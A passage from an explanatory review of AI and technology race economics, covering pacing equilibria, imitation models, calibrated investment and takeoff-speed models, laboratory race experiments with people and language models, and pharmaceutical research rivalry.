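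Fiercer rivalry lowers only the first limit. If a rival's progress reduced profit at 38 percent instead of 30, two firms would gain very little by racing together, and pacing would become possible at a hazard rate of 1 percent. Racing would remain possible up to 20 percent, because a firm would lose as much as before by slowing down against a rival that kept racing.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, each firm's speed depends only on the current positions, so the firms can pace without a grim trigger. A follower races until it catches up. A leader at the safety threshold may slow down and wait, giving up its lead because it expects both firms to pace once they are level. If the rival keeps racing instead, the leader may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for such a rival and then resumes racing ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than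 if it had never slowed down.

A grim trigger would allow permanent pacing from the same minimum hazard rate of 5 percent. It cannot help below that rate, because the firms prefer racing, which is the punishment, to pacing. When strategies can depend on past behaviour, cooperation may even be more dangerous than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some values at which racing and pacing are both equilibria, the firms would earn more by taking turns to advance beyond the safety threshold. Firms that have learned to trust each other might therefore take that risk instead of pacing.

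Pacing is also harder to begin once technology is well above the threshold, so the longer firms race before trying to pace, the less likely they are to manage it. In the example, at a hazard rate of 10 percent, two firms that are level would pause together only if safety research could catch up within about 3.2 years. If it needed longer, they would do better to keep racing, because during a pause they would still be exposed to the danger while their profits stopped growing.

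The last column of the table shows how long the firms can keep new capabilities hidden. A firm that breaks the arrangement builds a lead until its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but only at the same speed, so the lead is permanent. A longer lag before discovery allows a larger lead and makes racing more tempting. At a hazard rate of 25 percent, a firm prefers not to race, whatever its rival does, so it can pace without knowing what the rival is doing. However, under the weaker definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this part of the model, it is also possible at any lag that both firms race.

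They suggest that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race, where the first to finish took the prize, visible progress made firms rush. In this model, however, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond only by starting a race that both would rather avoid, so visibility deters sprints.

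This difference also limits what we can learn from the table about a winner-take-all race. The model has no final prize, so a firm that sprints earns more while it is ahead but never escapes its rival's response or the danger it has created. If it could win outright, as in the restraint condition, a lag of several years could be far too long, because the hidden lead would bring the firm both higher profits and a chance of never being punished.

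### When firms copy what works

The firms in these models work out their best strategies in advance. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that firms imitate one another. They simulate 100 firms that race in pairs. A firm is more likely to copy another if the other got better results. Occasionally a firm tries something new.

Each race has a fixed number of rounds. A safe firm pays 1 a round for precautions. An unsafe firm pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast. In every round, the two firms share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. A firm that is unsafe throughout has some chance of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The researchers compare firms that are always safe, firms that are always unsafe and firms with a conditional strategy,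 which are safe in the first round and then copy the rival's previous choice.

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize matters much more than the income. Two safe firms expect half the prize each. Two unsafe firms also expect half each if they avoid disaster, and they finish in two thirds of the time, so they earn more per round unless the chance of disaster exceeds one third. But an unsafe firm that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so imitation favours unsafe firms until the chance of disaster reaches 78 percent. Between those two thresholds, firms copy a strategy that leaves them all worse off than if they were all safe.

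In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to average earnings per round. The table gives the chance of disaster above which each statement is true. These thresholds are approximated from the payoffs in the paper, assuming that nobody detects unsafe work.

| | Short race for a large prize | Long race, where income matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Firms earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | 33% | 50% |
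| Imitation favours always being safe over always being unsafe | 78% | 64% |
| Imitation favours the conditional strategy over always being unsafe | 78% | 25% |

Retaliation works well in the long race because an unsafe firm has an advantage over a conditional one for only one round, after which the conditional firm matches its speed. In the short race, retaliation makes almost no difference because that one-round lead is enough to win the whole prize. Retaliation could be more effective than it is under these payoffs if followers were able to overtake the leader.

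In the long race, when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent, the conditional strategy can keep firms acting safely even though they would earn more if all acted unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out any harm a disaster might do to the public.

They also find that adding firms to a race makes the problem worse, because one unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Sharing the losses from a disaster among the firms does not change the results for the short race.

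Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, examined whether it matters who races against whom. When every firm had the same number of rivals, arranging the firms on a grid made hardly any difference. When a few firms had many rivals and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much less common in both short and long races. They suggest that a regulator could influence the whole population by focusing on a few well-connected firms.

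Experimenters have since tested people and language models on versions of Han's game. The game's weakest assumption for frontier AI may be that firms copy winning strategies. They can do this only after seeing how earlier races ended, and no race for AGI has finished.

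## What calibrated models say about the size of the effect

Most of the examples so far used invented numbers to show how a model works. To calibrate a model, an economist instead chooses numbers that make it reproduce certain facts or targets, then calculates what else it implies. For example, suppose three firms in a Tullock contest each spend 20. The formula for each firm's spending, V(n − 1)/n², then implies that the prize V is 90 and that each firm would spend 16.9 if a fourth joined. Matching the original 20 is no evidence for the model, because the prize could have been chosen to match any amount. A test would have to check the figure for four firms, which could be wrong.

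One calibrated model from 2026 estimates how far investment in the AI race exceeds the efficient level, and another from the same year estimates how much faster developers move than they would under a common limit.

### How much investment is excessive

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's BIS working paper *The AI investment race* treats the AI boom as a contest, played over time, for a few dominant market positions. As in the simpler contests, firms ignore the losses they cause their rivals, so together they invest more than the technology's returns to society justify. When the model is calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in a baseline that Rungcharoenkitkul considers conservative, and about three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. About a third of investment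 is therefore excess in the baseline, rising to about two thirds where demand is less elastic.

The model also shows how over-investment can end in a bust, with indebted firms selling their specialised hardware at fire-sale prices. The most likely buyers are other AI firms, which may also be short of money then, and each sale lowers the price for the next seller. The losses grow with debt, and the bust is deeper after a larger boom.

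Early commitment makes a bust more likely, because firms that rush to gain a head start give up the option of investing less if demand turns out weak.

Many of these firms also own stakes in one another. A chip maker or cloud company buys part of an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy its chips or computing power for several years. If the developer fails, its investor loses both the stake and the future sales. In the paper's network analysis, one firm's failure can spread to others, especially when the network is concentrated. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* warns that firms disclose the terms of such deals poorly, so a model calibrated to disclosed deals may miss some links.

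The annual report applies the same contest model to total commitments of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion over 2025 to 2030. It measures the industry's net surplus, which is revenue minus capital spending and debt service. The surplus shrinks as competition drives spending up, and it can turn negative in a scenario where AI disappoints. That scenario assumes that productivity drops by 50 percent, partnerships partly dissolve and indebted firms sell assets in a hurry. The analysis therefore shows how exposed the industry would be to such a disappointment, not how likely one is. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) had described the risks to the economy and to financial stability as moderate, but said the boom would last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations.

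According to the notes to *Progress and peril*, the first chapter of the BIS report, the calibration draws on AI deals and evidence from earlier technology booms. All four earlier booms in that chapter ended in recessions. If the calibration relies on those four, it cannot be used to estimate how often a boom ends without a bust.

The elasticity of demand matters even more, since changing it doubles the estimate of over-investment. A much simpler contest, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose three firms build data centres, each unit of capacity costs 1, and every unit earns the same price. An elasticity of 2 means that customers buy about 2 percent more for every 1 percent fall in price. In each row of the table, demand is just strong enough for a capacity of 100 to maximise the firms' combined profit.

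| Elasticity of demand | Capacity that maximises the firms' combined profit | Capacity that three competing firms build | Capacity that is best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 223 | 316 |
| 2 | 100 | 278 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 356 | 520 |

With an elasticity of 2, only half of what a new unit earns is extra revenue for the industry. The new unit also lowers prices, so existing capacity, most of which belongs to rivals, loses an amount equal to the other half. With an elasticity of 1.5, only a third is extra revenue, so each firm's expansion takes more revenue from its rivals and the firms overbuild by a larger factor.

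In every row, however, the three firms build less than would be best once we count what customers gain from lower prices. Whether they over-invest therefore depends on whose gains the efficient level includes. The surplus in the annual report leaves out anything customers gain beyond the price they pay. *The AI investment race* describes its benchmark as socially efficient, but if it measures surplus in the same way, the factor of 1.5 would show that the firms spend more than is in their own interest, and the data centres might still be worth building for society. We can't settle this from company accounts, which record what firms have spent and not what AI will be worth to its users.

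### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

We cannot use the BIS figures to work out how much a race speeds up AI, because a 50 percent increase in spending does not make progress 50 percent faster. Gan instead models the speed of progress directly. In his model, three developers go through what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months regardless of the share it chooses.

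The shared hazard is a catastrophe, either a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. Part of the danger comes from training stronger models, and part from each month a dangerous model is in use. Safety research lowers both. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Slowing down therefore gives developers more time to learn, but also exposes them to dangerous models for longer.

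The first developer to finish can still lose the prize. A head start of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. The prize is half of the industry's value at the end of the takeoff period, and the developers split the other half equally.

In the calibration, a developer that delays by one more month loses about 2.75 percent of its expected future value, 0.25 percent because profits arrive later and 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. In return, catastrophe becomes less likely, but a developer that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the industry's danger. It therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three developers would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about three times 2.75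 percent, or 8.3 percent.

A common rule sets the same research share for all three. Nobody falls behind a rival, so the loss from a month of delay is only 0.25 percent, and the whole reduction in danger counts. The table applies Gan's formulas to the race, the common rule and two cases in between.

| | Improvement in the chance of survival needed to justify a month of delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
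|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: speed affects who wins, and each developer counts a third of the danger | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed affects who wins, but each developer counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins, but each developer counts a third of the danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

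The developers can finish with a research share of 0.06 percent only because their computing power keeps growing. It grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, so that share ends up being more computing power than a developer had in total at the start. The model takes this growth as given, but investors might not keep paying for it for almost six years if developers used such a small share of their computing power to improve their models. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

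The delay is also long because the developers are patient, discounting future profits at only 3 percent a year. At 9 percent a year, a month of delay would cost them 0.75 percent of the value of those profits under the common rule. They would then choose the outcome in the third row, with a takeoff period of 55 months and a 12 percent probability of catastrophe.

### Dividing the blame

The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. How much of the gap comes from the contest for the prize depends on what we remove first. If speed stops affecting who wins, while each developer still counts only a third of the danger, the probability falls to 12 percent, so the contest seems to account for 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If the developers instead begin by counting all the danger they add, the probability falls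 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards takes away only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap.

The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger needs three times as large a benefit before it will accept a delay. This raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 percent without the contest, but from 2.75 to 8.3 percent with it. Removing either cause slows the race a lot, so whichever we remove first accounts for most of the gap. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, which attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. Averaging is a sensible convention, but no observation of the industry could show that 65 percent is correct.

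The split also changes with the level of danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap shrinks to 21 points. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if we remove it first, 20 percent if we remove it second, and 44 percent on average.

### What slows the race in the model

If all three developers published their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same frontier. A developer that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so it could not improve its odds of winning, and it would share fully in the added danger. Gan shows that developers would then slow down as much as they would under the common rule. Aghion and colleagues' result that too much imitation slows innovation comes from a similar loss of incentive, but in Gan's model the slower pace makes everyone safer.

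This result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A developer that delayed publication would gain a head start, and keeping some research private would bring back part of the contest. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings. It covers the danger of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but not the danger that people might misuse the published research.

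One developer's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If it alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. If the rivals did not respond, the probability would still fall to 61 percent, so most of the benefit comes from removing the restrained developer's own third of the danger.

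That benefit depends on the assumption that each developer's work creates its own danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology, so a firm that slowed down would not make the race safer unless its rival slowed down too. Rivals might even speed up. In Gan's baseline, where the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of a developer's business, a slight slowdown by one developer has almost no effect on the others. With a smaller prize, the others would speed up in response.

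The paper also examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside audits but does not limit research, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if audits led developers to do more safety work. Raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. Developers also feel safer going faster, so they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which offsets part of the benefit. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the probability would be 4 percent.

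Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If that research produced 25 percent more knowledge and developers kept their research share unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the developers would speed up, bringing the probability back to 66 percent.

A reduction of 21 percentage points would be large for a voluntary agreement, but the model does not show that the accord would lead to that much safety research. The finding that the accord would not affect speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits can change only safety research. If an auditor's findings led a company's board to postpone a training run, the accord would slow that company down.

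### What the fit can and cannot establish

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not predictions of the model. Gan assumes that racing developers devote half of their computing power to research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The model's results are the comparisons, such as the 69 months under a common rule.

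Fitting the contest in this way attributes to it everything the rest of the model cannot explain. At a research share of 50 percent, one more month of delay would raise the chance of survival by 8.3 percent. Discounting and the uncounted danger can explain why developers pass up improvements of up to 0.75 percent, so the fit attributes the rest to the contest. Any other reason for hurrying would also be counted as part of the contest. For example, a better AI model brings in more revenue during the takeoff period, but the developers in this model care only about what they have at the end.

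Developers might also hurry because they think the danger is low. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 15 percent, the contest accounts for only 35 percent of the gap, even when we remove it first. At about 11.8 percent, it accounts for none. Below that level, developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest, so the model cannot reproduce the assumed share at any contest strength. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan points out that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. A high research share could therefore mean that the contest is strong or that developers are not very worried, and we cannot tell which from the share alone.

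The fit also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. A month of delay lets developers learn more about safety, a gain of about 11 percent whether the takeoff period lasts 9 months or 18. But it also adds a month of exposure, a loss of 2.6 percent in an 18-month takeoff and 6.4 percent in a 9-month one, where the same total danger is spread over fewer months. In the 9-month case, a developer whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either to slow down almost completely or to go as fast as it could, so 50 percent cannot be an equilibrium.

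Takeoff periods this short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. Despite the failure, the contest still matters in the model. If Gan keeps the contest strength from his baseline instead of refitting it, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff period put 95 percent of their computing power into research. Removing the contest first still closes more than 90 percent of the gap.

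The race depends heavily on the strength of the contest. Halving that strength lowers the research share from 50 to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling it raises the research share to 95 percent, which is all the computing power left after safety research. The developers would then serve no customers, which they accept only because the model gives them no revenue during the race.

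The outcome under the common rule depends on whether safety research works, but not on the strength of the contest. If developers learned nothing about safety as time passed, delay would only prolong their exposure to risk, so they would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

The model makes testable predictions. If one of the three developers left and the other two accounted for all the danger, each would cut its research share from 50 to 11 percent. Adding a fourth developer would raise the share to 95 percent if the same total danger were spread over all four. Records of how developers divided their computing power before and after a rival left or joined would test the model better than its match with a share it was built to reproduce.

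## What people and language models do in laboratory races

People in laboratory races often respond to incentives in the direction the models predict, but they tend to spend more and give up later than predicted.

### Followers who stay in the race

Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tested the model from Harris and Vickers's paper of the same name. In that model, the leader spends more than the follower, and both spend less as the gap between them widens. In the experiment, the first player to win ten rounds won the race, and investing more than the other player in a round did not guarantee winning it.

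The results gave the theory only limited support. Leaders did not spend more than followers who were close behind, and the race did not become a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level spent more as they approached the finish, as predicted. But players generally spent more the further they had progressed, so Zizzo was not sure that the theory explained the increase.

Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) point out in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* that Zizzo's players had a limited budget. The results therefore combine the players' responses to the gap with their efforts to make their money last.

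*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested a version of the race by Fudenberg and colleagues in which a small lead can decide the outcome. Ninety-four participants played 470 races in pairs. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 tokens, or two points for 0.8 tokens. If both invested, each also received a free point, representing a spillover. The first to reach 16 points won 20 tokens, and players who tied split the prize.

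In equilibrium, a follower two or more points behind quits immediately. The table compares the predictions with the average number of points players bought per round. The longer races started near 0 points and the shorter ones near 8.

| Position at the start of a round | Prediction | Longer races | Shorter races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1 if at least two points ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
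| Follower | 0 if at least two points behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, level players spent the most and followers the least, but followers quit far less often than they should have. Some of their spending was consistent with the theory, because the averages include rounds with a one-point gap, where a follower may still try to catch up. The rest rarely led to a win. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

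Followers also spent less with practice. Participants who played the shorter races first bought an average of 0.97 points per round when behind, then 0.59 in the longer races that followed. Those who played the longer races first averaged 1.10 when behind, then 0.95 in the shorter races.

Followers bought about one point more after rounds with a spillover than after rounds without one. Kassab and Xie interpret this as evidence that spillovers encourage investment. However, a spillover occurs only when both players have just invested, so the result may partly show that followers who are still investing tend to keep investing.

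They also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate on their research. Players were more likely to cooperate when they started level than when one started ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. We would expect this if cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation.

Breitmoser and colleagues ran experiments on endless races for a series of prizes. Theory predicts that a small change in the rules of these races can determine whether competition continues or one player becomes permanently dominant. The players' strategies changed much less than the theory predicts.

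Breitmoser and colleagues could reproduce most of this behaviour by assuming a quantal response, meaning that players choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. Suppose investing is worth one token more than not investing. A player who never makes mistakes always invests, while one who sometimes does might invest 73 percent of the time. If a small change in the rules made investing worth one token less than not investing, the first player would stop investing and the second would still invest 27 percent of the time. Among players like the second, exit thresholds like those in the coin-toss race would look like gradual declines in investment.

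### Spending more than the prize is worth

Mago and colleagues removed the budget limit and shortened the race. In their experiment, 108 students each played 20 contests, against a new opponent every time. The first player to win two rounds won the contest. In the simplest version, the prize was 100 francs, a laboratory currency, and each round was a Tullock contest.

| | Equilibrium | Observed |
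|---|---|---|
| First round, each player | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Second round, winner of the first | 14.1 | 28.5 |
| Second round, loser of the first | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Third round, each player | 25 | 32.5 |
| Average total per player | 32 | 60.8 |
| Contests that ended in two rounds | 75% | 61% |

Two players together spent about 122 francs competing for a prize of 100, so rent dissipation was 122 percent instead of the predicted 64 percent. Each player lost 11 francs per contest on average.

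Theory and behaviour differed most in how much players spent after losing the first round. If a contest reaches a third round, each player should spend 25 francs for an even chance of winning 100, so reaching that round is worth 25 francs. Winning the second round would therefore gain the first-round loser 25 francs. It would gain the first-round winner 75, the difference between the 100-franc prize and the value of playing a third round. In theory, the loser should spend a third as much as the winner. In the experiment, losers spent 82 percent as much as winners, and more than they had spent in the first round.

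This persistence was expensive. Because players also overspent in the third round, reaching it was worth only about 17 francs. A first-round loser got there 39 percent of the time and paid 23.5 for the chance, so it could expect

0.39 × 17 − 23.5 ≈ −17.

The loser could have quit at no further cost. Against an opponent spending 28.5 francs, even the loser's first franc would have raised the chance of reaching the third round by only 1/28.5. That increase was worth about 0.6 francs, less than the franc spent, so a player who cared only about money and expected the opponent to spend that much would have quit.

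Players also overspent in the other two versions. When each round carried a prize of 25 francs, they spent 76.3 on average, compared with the 50.5 that the theory predicts. When luck also mattered more, they spent 58.2, compared with a predicted 21.3. In this last version, the theory predicts that the winner and loser of the first round will spend equally in the second, and they spent nearly the same amount, 24.4 and 23.3. Leaders therefore seem to spend more because they have more to gain, not because winning has made them confident.

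Overspending fell with practice but was still clear in the last five of the 20 contests. In the simplest version, people's average spending ranged from 11 to 128 francs per contest, although the theory predicts 32 for everyone.

Mago and colleagues discuss several explanations, including mistakes, a desire to do better than the opponent and the pleasure of winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about half of the participants spent money trying to win a contest with no prize, which neither firm in a standard model would do.

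Sunk costs may also have influenced spending. Players who had spent more in the first two rounds spent more in the third, but the same pattern would appear if some players simply spent heavily in every round.

Martin Shubik's dollar auction, published in 1971, shows that spending can escalate even when players ignore sunk costs. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and another a dollar. If the first player stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and her rival stops, she loses only 5 cents, so the higher bid is worth making if she thinks he is more than 10 percent likely to stop. He then faces the same choice. Shubik reported that people often paid much more than a dollar in total, though he was describing a party game, not a controlled experiment.

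The calculation would be the same if the bids had reached $5, because each new bid costs 10 cents more and could still win a dollar. Every bid can be rational if the bidder thinks the rival might be about to stop. The trap also requires that a single bid can retake the lead. In the best-of-three contest, a player who has lost the first round must win two more, so the same reasoning cannot justify what the losers spent.

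### Speed and safety in a race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, gave players a different choice. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others failed a comprehension test, could not find a partner in time or dropped out. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. The game was a variant of one that Han and colleagues had simulated with firms that copy one another.

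In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, as the table shows.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onward, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100, or each won 50 if they were level.

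A winner could lose everything, including its earlier income. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The same rule applied to players who tied, but not to a player who finished behind.

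Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitude to risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which Unsafe play was somewhat more common. One caption in the paper reverses this last result, but the regression estimates and the signs of the statistical tests both support it.

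The rules may explain why the difference between 60 and 90 percent mattered so little. The next table shows what a player can expect in a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and it adds little risk even in the most dangerous version. The maximum risk therefore affects how many Unsafe moves are worth making much more than whether any are. Both players can see this, so a rival is unlikely to stay Safe throughout.

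The researchers found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. The estimate implies that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time after a rival did. When the researchers allowed each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe, the estimated effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

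The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raises the estimated chance of Unsafe from 50 to about 57 percent. This result is barely significant, and only when the analysis also accounts for each player's first move. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, being one step further behind lowers the estimated chance from 50 to about 46 percent. Position has no clear effect in either direction in a simpler analysis that estimates one overall effect.

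If the same person takes more risks when behind than when ahead, the effect could be hard to see. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than its rival, so leaders tend to be the people most willing to take risks, and they may keep choosing Unsafe while ahead.

Followers also have a financial reason, besides fear, to choose Unsafe. Only winners and tied players can lose everything, so a follower who expects to lose the race can collect the higher income from Unsafe without that danger. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe would do best to choose Unsafe eight times and Safe once. That player would finish half a step behind and keep 16.6, while a tie would be worth 6.8 on average.

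### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham and colleagues had each of seven language models play the same two-player game against itself. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with those of the 340 people. The table covers six of the models. Its last three columns show how many players resembled each of several types the researchers had identified among the people.

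| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Cautious start | Aggressive start | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

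GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its individual races followed different patterns. The types are only a rough guide, because the boundaries between them are unclear even among people. A second method grouped races by their exact sequence of moves and positions and produced eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

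As expected, the 340 people varied more than repeated runs of one model. One person playing 60 races might also have made choices similar to one another. The seven models differed greatly, so a mixed group of models would look more like a human population than any single model does.

The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt told it to act as an executive who was comfortable with risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). When the prompt didn't assign GPT-5.4-nano that role, its position made almost no difference to how often it chose Unsafe.

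A model can also make plausible moves without being able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When they described the same game through different stories, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. They did not report the same tests for the seven newer models, which may understand the game much better.

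Theory did not predict people's behaviour well in this game either. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which players copy successful strategies. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of that model, when success strongly influences copying, players choose Unsafe 98 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 2 percent of the time at 90 percent. People showed no such drop, and the model fits their behaviour best when success has little influence on copying.

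### From a few dollars to billions

The stakes in these experiments were small. In Kassab and Xie's races, the prize was worth 5 Canadian dollars, and a follower could stay in for 5 cents a round. In the best-of-three contests, the prize was worth 4 US dollars, only two of the 20 contests counted towards a participant's pay, and everyone received $15 at the start to cover losses. Someone might pay a few cents to continue because they enjoy winning or find sitting out boring, so we cannot predict what a company's board would do by scaling up a student's overspending.

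Higher stakes could reduce overspending, because a board has more reason than a student to calculate carefully and can pay analysts. But Mago and colleagues mention a conjecture that the pleasure of winning grows with the prize, in which case overspending might persist. Executives also spend mostly other people's money, while participants' losses come out of their own pay. An executive who would lose his position if the company left the race might keep it in longer than its owners want.

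After several races against different opponents, participants also overspent less and followers gave up more readily. A board will decide whether to abandon a frontier AI programme very few times, so it may behave more like a first-time participant than an experienced one.

The experiments cast doubt on the theory's sharp prediction that a small lead drives followers out. Participants knew the prize, the costs and exactly how far behind they were, so followers should have found it easy to see that they ought to quit, but many stayed in. AI developers know much less about the prize and their rivals' positions, so it would be surprising if a small lead reliably made followers quit. The prediction that followers spend less than leaders has more support, but the results are mixed. It held in Kassab and Xie's races and in the simplest best-of-three contests, but not in Zizzo's races.

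The two AI-race studies do not help to settle this, because their players choose how careful to be, not how much to invest. In the game, Unsafe brings faster progress and more income at once, but a developer that builds a larger data centre to go faster has to pay for it first. A follower's switch from Safe to Unsafe might be some evidence of how a struggling company would treat its safety testing, but not of whether it would borrow another $10 billion to catch up.

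## What earlier technology races show

If two companies in a real industry raise their research budgets in the same year, each may be trying to keep up with the other. Or they may both have seen the same opportunity or believed the same forecast. A researcher has to rule out these other explanations before treating the increases as evidence of racing.

### Drug companies and their rivals' budgets

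*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) studied how ten large drug companies, five American and five European, funded the search for new drugs over more than 17 years. Together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The companies supplied confidential figures for each narrowly defined programme, such as the one on ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. These figures are much more useful than a company's total budget, which doesn't show which rivals it faces in any one area.

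Cockburn (1999), in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?*, likens the simplest theory of racing to the Klondike gold rush. News of gold brought everyone at once, and each nugget one digger found left fewer for the rest. If drug research worked like this, companies would raise their spending on a programme together, and each would get less from its research when its rivals did well.

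But companies might also raise their spending together because a university laboratory had discovered something useful to all of them. To allow for this, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treated them as news that might prompt companies to invest. They then checked whether a company's spending still moved with its rivals'.

Drug companies' spending on programmes was only very weakly correlated with other companies' spending, and the correlation did not hold up after accounting for scientific opportunities. Changes in their spending were not correlated either. The best predictor of what a company spent on a programme was what it had spent the year before, and its sales of similar drugs had a small effect.

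The prediction about nuggets failed too. A company whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average was about 2 percent more productive itself, measured by important patents per research dollar. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as a spillover, in which companies learned from one another's discoveries. They used lists of highly cited papers to try to rule out the possibility that some areas were more promising for everyone, but those lists probably miss some of what makes an area promising.

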